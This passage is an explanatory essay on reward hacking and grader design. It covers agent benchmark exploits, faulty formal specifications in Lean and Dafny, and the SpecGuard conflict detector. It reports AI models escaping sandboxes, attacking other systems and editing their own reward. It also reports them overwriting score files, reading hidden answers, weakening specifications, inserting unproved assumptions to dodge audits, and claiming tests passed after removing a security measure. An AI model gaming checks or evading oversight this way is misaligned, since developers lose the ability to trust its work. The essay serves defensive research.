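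Anthropic trained a version of Claude on 80 of its worst environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did so to a comparable degree. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the trained model as Opus-class, which makes it far larger than the models in most of the training experiments so far.

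A run in which every environment is bad is little evidence of what happens when a tenth are bad. But Zhang measured only whether the model became worse at programming, and a model could pass that test and still have learned to look for exploits. Ordinary safety tests might not reveal this either, since the model described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* misbehaved only where it expected to be graded.

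Monitoring can also limit the harm from an exploit. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built tools to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. An alert may limit an attack on another company's servers, but it doesn't fix whatever made the attack earn a reward.

### When repair converges

In the digit task, repair is sure to finish. The five-test grader leaves 95 inputs untested, and any wrong function it accepts must be wrong on at least one of them. Adding that input as a test rules out the function, along with every other function that is wrong there. After at most 95 repairs, the grader runs all 100 tests and has no exploits. The developer can know this without searching for more exploits, because no inputs remain untested.

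When a function takes two 64-bit integers, repairing exploits one at a time makes almost no progress, because each repair covers one pair of inputs and a billion repairs would leave almost every pair untested. Requiring a proof of correctness with each function removes all of these exploits in one step. Repair converges quickly when a single change can remove a whole class of exploits.

The same difference decides how well repair works for agents. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks whose graders they attacked and repaired before release. These four attacks succeeded against early versions:

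| Attack | Repair | What the repair rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the file that holds the reward | Send the score through a channel the agent can't write to | Every way of editing the score |
| A program reads the expected outputs from disk and passes 62 of 133 tests | Run the agent's code without permission to read them | Every way of reading those files |
| The agent hides the official tool in a compressed file and unpacks it during grading | Scan all the agent's files for official code, including inside compressed files | Copies that the scan recognises |
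| A cache returns stored outputs for repeated inputs, for a speed-up of 194 times (the reference solution manages 38) | Change the inputs on every timed call | Caches that depend on exact repeats |

The repairs to the reward file and the expected outputs remove the agent's access, so they work however clever the agent is, provided the operating system enforces its permissions. The scan has to recognise a forbidden tool, and an agent might store the tool in a form the scan can't decode. The Qwen Team's monitor also relies on recognition, which is why its list keeps growing. Where the team could cut off the internet, it no longer needed to list the websites that might hold a solution. But some tasks need the internet, and in those the agent can use the same tools for legitimate work and for exploits.

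A developer can use the exploits already found to estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new one. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance is roughly the number of exploits seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. If 10,000 attempts turn up 30 different exploits and 12 of them appear only once, the next attempt has about a 0.12% chance of revealing a new one. If every exploit has turned up many times, the search has found nearly all the exploits that the current model produces with any frequency. The estimate doesn't apply to a stronger model, which may try things that the current one can't.

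Even repairs that work can add faults. In Rajan's repair loop, most of the tests rejected the correct solution. Some repairs are still worth making long before the search for exploits converges, because faults tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 answers per exercise identified where Zhang's tests would reward wrong programs, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded answers. In another benchmark, for agents that use software tools, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success. However, only seven of the 58 studies Gupta and Joshi survey tested a defence against learnable exploits during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

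Anthropic says that reducing exploits "becomes harder as models advance", and the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve. Cheating rates for released models don't show a simple trend. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates measure how finished models behave, not how many exploits remain in the environments that trained them.

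The Qwen Team's conclusion fits the setting the team studied, where tests stand in for what a user wanted and an agent can act on much of its environment, but it doesn't hold for every grader. The 100-test grader for the digit task, run on plain tables, will reject every wrong table from any future model, so nobody will ever need to update it.

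## Whether a proof covers what the task meant

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that the function meets a written specification. The specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and a proof checker would correctly accept it.

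The developer forgot to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. If this requirement only means that every number in one list also appears in the other, a function that turns (3, 1, 3) into (1, 3) passes. Requiring each number to appear equally often in both lists fixes this, and the developer can then prove a theorem that every input has exactly one acceptable output. The theorem doesn't cover running time, or whether the function leaves the original list unchanged. It would also still hold if the developer wrote "ascending" but wanted "descending".

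Write $S(a)=1$ when answer $a$ meets the specification. For a proved grader, the guarantee splits into two claims:

$$\forall a:\; V(a)=1 \Rightarrow S(a)=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall a:\; S(a)=1 \Rightarrow C(a)=1.$$

A soundness proof establishes the claim on the left. Nobody can formally prove the claim on the right, that no wrong answer meets the specification, because $C$ stands for what the author meant, and the specification is the only formal version of that. The empty-list function is a counterexample to that claim for the first sorting specification.

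### Statements that are too easy and statements that are false

The best evidence on how often specifications go wrong comes from formal mathematics, where the theorem's statement is the specification and the model's proof is the answer. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean statements that researchers use to test AI provers. Gupta and Joshi cite the audit as evidence that even formal proofs are open to grading errors. The collections have 13 released versions, which contain 10,318 problems when each version is counted separately. Programs that scan for known hazards produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable proof of a defect.

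Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and most findings are warnings, such as that a statement divides by a quantity without ruling out zero. A language model that reviewed the warnings for one collection, ProverBench, dismissed about a third of them. ProverBench also contains 208 of the 398 proven defects, and nearly all of those 208 seem to come from 199 places where its files assume something without proof.

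The scan also misses most of the defects a careful reader would catch. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 statements from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics. The audit found 104 statements (28%) that are mathematically false and another 100 (27%) that are not false but don't match the original problem. The automatic scan proved a defect in only five of the 371 statements in ProofNet's original release. The two audits may have used different releases, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

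Some of the mistakes come from Lean's arithmetic. Every function in Lean has to return something for every input, so dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement "if $a-b=0$, then $a=b$" is true in ordinary arithmetic but can't be proved in Lean for natural numbers, because it fails when $a=2$ and $b=3$. The statement "some number $y$ makes $5/y$ equal to 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic but easy to prove in Lean by taking $y=0$.

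For training, the direction of the mistake matters most. A theorem has the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion follows", and the effect of a mistake depends on where it occurs:

| Mistake | Effect on the statement | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the conclusion is missing | Easier to prove | Rewards less than the task asked for |
| The hypotheses contradict each other | Trivially true | Rewards a proof of nothing |
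| A hypothesis is missing | Harder to prove, or false | Often gives no reward |
| The conclusion is wrong | Often false | Gives no reward if false |

One ProverBench problem asks for the whole-number solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$. The source had swapped two variables in the answer, and the Lean version also omitted the definition $u=y-2x$, so the theorem requires $x+u\sqrt{3}=(2+\sqrt{3})^n$ for every $u$ and $n$. When $x=0$, $y=1$ and $u=0$, the original equation holds, but $x+u\sqrt{3}$ is 0 and $(2+\sqrt{3})^n$ is at least 1. The theorem therefore has no proof, and a sound grader will never reward any attempt at it.

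Exploits arise when a formal statement is easier to prove than the problem it was meant to express. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, had hypotheses that no object could satisfy, so any conclusion followed from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how an AI system called Aristotle proved the formal version of problem 124 in a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, which nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial but valid proof of it.

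If the grader is sound, the 104 false statements in ProofNet can't produce exploits. Only the other 100 could lead the grader to reward a proof of the wrong thing, and some of those may be harder to prove than the original problems.

Experts can also misjudge whether an error makes a statement weaker or stronger. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list missing hypotheses among the mistakes that make a statement weaker, although a theorem with fewer hypotheses claims more. Their example is an exercise about linear maps on a finite-dimensional space, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem holds without that hypothesis, although they write that it needs it, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, provides the subspace that the exercise asks for in any dimension. The Lean statement is a true generalisation of the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

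Impossible statements and weakened ones both distort test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with proven defects, all impossible as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Replacing ProofNet's weakened statements with corrected ones lowered the provers' pass rates.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* tested models on writing the formal statement as well as the proof. The best published accuracies were 97% for translating problems into Lean and 69% for proving the results. If the two steps failed independently, the combined pipeline would solve about 67% of problems. It solved about 36%, and the researchers traced much of the shortfall to mismatches between the formal and informal statements.

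Language models are not yet reliable judges of such mismatches. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave 92 problems, many with known errors, to GPT-5.2 and asked it about six types of error in each. It caught 91% of the real errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. They suggest using a model to pick out statements for experts to read and letting the experts make the final decision.

### Weakening the specification to earn reward

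When a model proves a mathematical theorem, the statement usually stays fixed. A model that writes verified software often submits a single file with the specification, the code and the proof, so it can edit the specification to make the proof easier. A program verifier such as Dafny reads the file, works out what must be true for the code to meet its specification, and passes these conditions to an automatic solver. The specification consists mainly of *preconditions*, which restrict the inputs, and *postconditions*, which the result must satisfy.

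Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function that finds a value $x$ in an array. It returns the position $i$ of the first match, or the array's length if there is none. The specification has three postconditions:

1. $i$ is between 0 and the array's length.
2. If $i$ is less than the length, the item at position $i$ is $x$.
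3. No item before position $i$ is $x$.

If a model deletes the third postcondition, a function that always returns the array's length will verify. The function would also verify if the model added a precondition that the array must be empty. The model could also keep the specification and tell the solver to assume whatever it can't prove.

Ma and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters against live verifiers and ran an audit on every submission. One half of the audit extracts the specification from the submitted file and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. Reformatting is allowed, but changing, adding or dropping a clause is not. The other half looks for instructions that make the verifier accept something without proof, unless the task's author put them there. The scores make an honest attempt worth more than a dishonest success:

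| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Full proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

At the start of training on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. Some failures may have come from careless changes, since the models were rewriting whole files. The failure rate fell in every DafnyBench run and was near zero for the largest model. On SWE-Proof, a set of tasks based on real software issues, the largest model's failure rate ended at 0.4% when it wrote both code and proof.

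The same audit set the penalties and produced these percentages, as with the Qwen Team's monitor. Comparing specifications is less exposed to that problem because it matches each submission against one known text, so a new kind of edit fails the check just as an old one does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the search for unproved assumptions is only as good as its list of forbidden constructs.

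In one reported case, a task had a specification that no program could meet. The model worked this out and inserted an unproved assumption. The verifier reported that every obligation held, but the audit penalised the submission. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. Because the specification was impossible to meet, only a dishonest proof could have earned the verification bonus.

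An intact specification can still be a poor one. In SWE-Proof, the specification describes a small Python model of the behaviour an issue requires, while the repair is a patch to the project's code, so the proof doesn't cover the patch. In one experiment the agent had to deliver both a verified program and a patch. In the last evaluation, 87.2% of 109 issues had a verified program, but only 72.5% had a patch that passed the project's hidden tests. At least 16 issues therefore had a valid proof alongside a patch that failed, though some of those tests may be faulty.

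### Proving that a task contradicts itself

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a system that looks for impossible tasks before an agent sees them, because such tasks can reward only exploits. The system checks whether a coding task's description and its tests can both be satisfied. In one of the paper's examples, a corrupted test led an agent to remove a security measure that the description had told it to keep. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

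SpecGuard uses three language-model agents. The first reads the description and the existing code and writes the intended behaviour as a function in Lean. It does not see the tests, because a corrupted test could otherwise influence this specification. The second translates the tests into Lean. The third writes a connector, which runs the function on each test's inputs and compares the result with the expected one.

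A task from Django, a web framework, shows how short the proof can be. The description says that years must have four digits, so year 1 becomes "0001". The corrupted test demands "001". Lean runs the specification on the input 1, gets "0001", and confirms that it differs from "001". Any program that agrees with the specification must return "0001" here and must therefore fail the test. One computation covers every possible program, so the result is a "for every" claim with a certificate:

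$$\forall a:\; V(a)=1 \Rightarrow S(a)=0.$$

Here $V$ is the test suite and $S$ is agreement with the generated function. In words, every program that passes the tests violates the specification.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. SpecGuard can answer "conflict", "no conflict" or "inconclusive". Some conflict verdicts come with a Lean proof, and others rest only on running the specification. The table gives percentages of tasks. Its last column shows how often SpecGuard reported a conflict when the tests had not been altered:

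| Model | Conflict found | Conflict proved in Lean | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarm on unaltered tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested as a plain language-model judge, reading each task and its tests and voting five times. It found 60.2% of the conflicts, slightly more than SpecGuard did with the same model. But it declared the other 39.8% free of conflict, while SpecGuard did so for 8.1% and marked the rest of the conflicts it missed as inconclusive. The judge's false-alarm rate was 2.3%, lower than SpecGuard's.

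False alarms matter more when few tasks are broken. If 5% of a developer's tasks contain a conflict, the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol imply that only about one in three conflict verdicts is right. The true share may be higher, because some of the unaltered tests could also be faulty, as OpenAI's audit found for SWE-bench Verified. Treating inconclusive tasks as suspect would catch about 92% of the conflicts but would also hold back about 24% of the unaltered tasks.

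#### Whether the certificates are about the task

A Lean proof shows that the generated specification and the translated tests contradict each other, but not that either one matches the original. An annotator with more than two years of professional Lean experience examined 60 certificates, 15 from each of four models, all from tasks where the verdict was right. The annotator found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3. With only 60 certificates, the overall share of faithful ones could plausibly be from about 76% to 93%.

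One certificate came from a task in matplotlib, a plotting library. The altered test required an error where the task description called for none. The generated specification could not represent an error, so the connector returned "false" without checking what the test required. The verdict was correct and Lean had checked the theorem properly, but the theorem was unrelated to the test, so the proof would have succeeded whatever the test required.

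Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 incorrect verdicts and found the connector at fault in 69% of them, a wrong or overly narrow specification in 20%, and the translation of the tests in 8%. Lean's proof checking caused none of them. Giving the system the original tests along with the altered ones made the connection easier and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of proved conflicts from 51.1% to 67.0%. However, a developer who had the original tests would have little need for the system.

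The method also found conflicts that nobody had planted. The researchers collected 22 cases from recent GitHub projects in which a person had confirmed that a test was wrong. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine of them, eight with a Lean proof. It cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

#### Why a conflict proof is not a soundness proof

The claim that a grader accepts only programs that meet the specification ends in $S(a)=1$. The formula that SpecGuard proves differs from it only in that digit, but the practical difference is large. SpecGuard would find no conflict between the five-test grader for the digit task and its specification, because the correct table passes all five tests, yet the grader also accepts $10^{95}-1$ wrong tables. Even a grader that accepts every program can't conflict with a specification that some program meets.

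Biyani and Dvijotham point out that a "no conflict" verdict also doesn't prove that some program satisfies both the description and the tests. A developer could try to prove the soundness claim with the same Lean specification, but the attempt should fail for ordinary test suites. SpecGuard is useful for removing tasks in which every accepted answer is wrong, although the remaining tasks may still have exploits.

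### One specification or every answer

The case for relying on specifications is that they replace many judgements with one. A policy may submit thousands of programs for a task, but someone can finish reading the task's single specification before training starts. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* makes this case most strongly, arguing that a proof against an explicit specification is the strongest practical check available.

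A specification is often short. Ma and colleagues report a median length of 16 lines for specifications in DafnyBench and 117 for those in SWE-Proof. A reader also has to correct a mistake in it only once, and the correction applies to all future answers. When someone points out that the empty list satisfies "sorted", the missing clause is obvious, and adding it rules out every function that drops or invents numbers. Faults in a specification are often easy to confirm once someone points them out, as the defender of easy checking said about flaws in software.

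But a reader who approves a specification is accepting that *every* answer that meets it is correct, and "correct" is defined only by what the author intended. A reader who sees "the output is in ascending order" may think of ordinary sorting functions and approve it. Nobody would write a sorting function that returns an empty list, but a policy in training might. Even in formal mathematics, where the statements are only a few lines long, *Ground False* found that 56% of ProofNet's statements were unfaithful in one direction or the other.

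Developers can test a specification, rather than rely on one reading of it, by checking that it accepts a known good answer and rejects several plausible bad ones, such as the empty list. They can prove that some answer meets it, which rules out impossible tasks, or that it allows only one output for each input. They can also have two people write specifications separately and then try to prove them equivalent. If one person forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, the proof fails, and an input such as (3, 1) shows where the two disagree.

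Biyani and Dvijotham did something close to this on 187 small programming tasks with specifications written by people. Lean proved the model's specification equivalent to the human one in 180 cases, or 96.3%. So models can already write specifications that agree with an expert's for short, self-contained functions. But the proof can't detect a misunderstanding that the model and the expert share, which is more likely when both work from the same ambiguous description. The result is also weak evidence about larger projects, where the connector often failed to match two accounts of the same behaviour.

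Sometimes the intention is incomplete. In 51 of the 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, the disputed test concerned behaviour that the description never mentions. One description covered joining matrices side by side, but the altered test checked multiplying them. SpecGuard's specification covered only the joining, so its inconclusive verdict was right. Reading the description more carefully wouldn't have settled what the multiplication should return, so someone who knows what the project is for would have to decide and add it to the specification.
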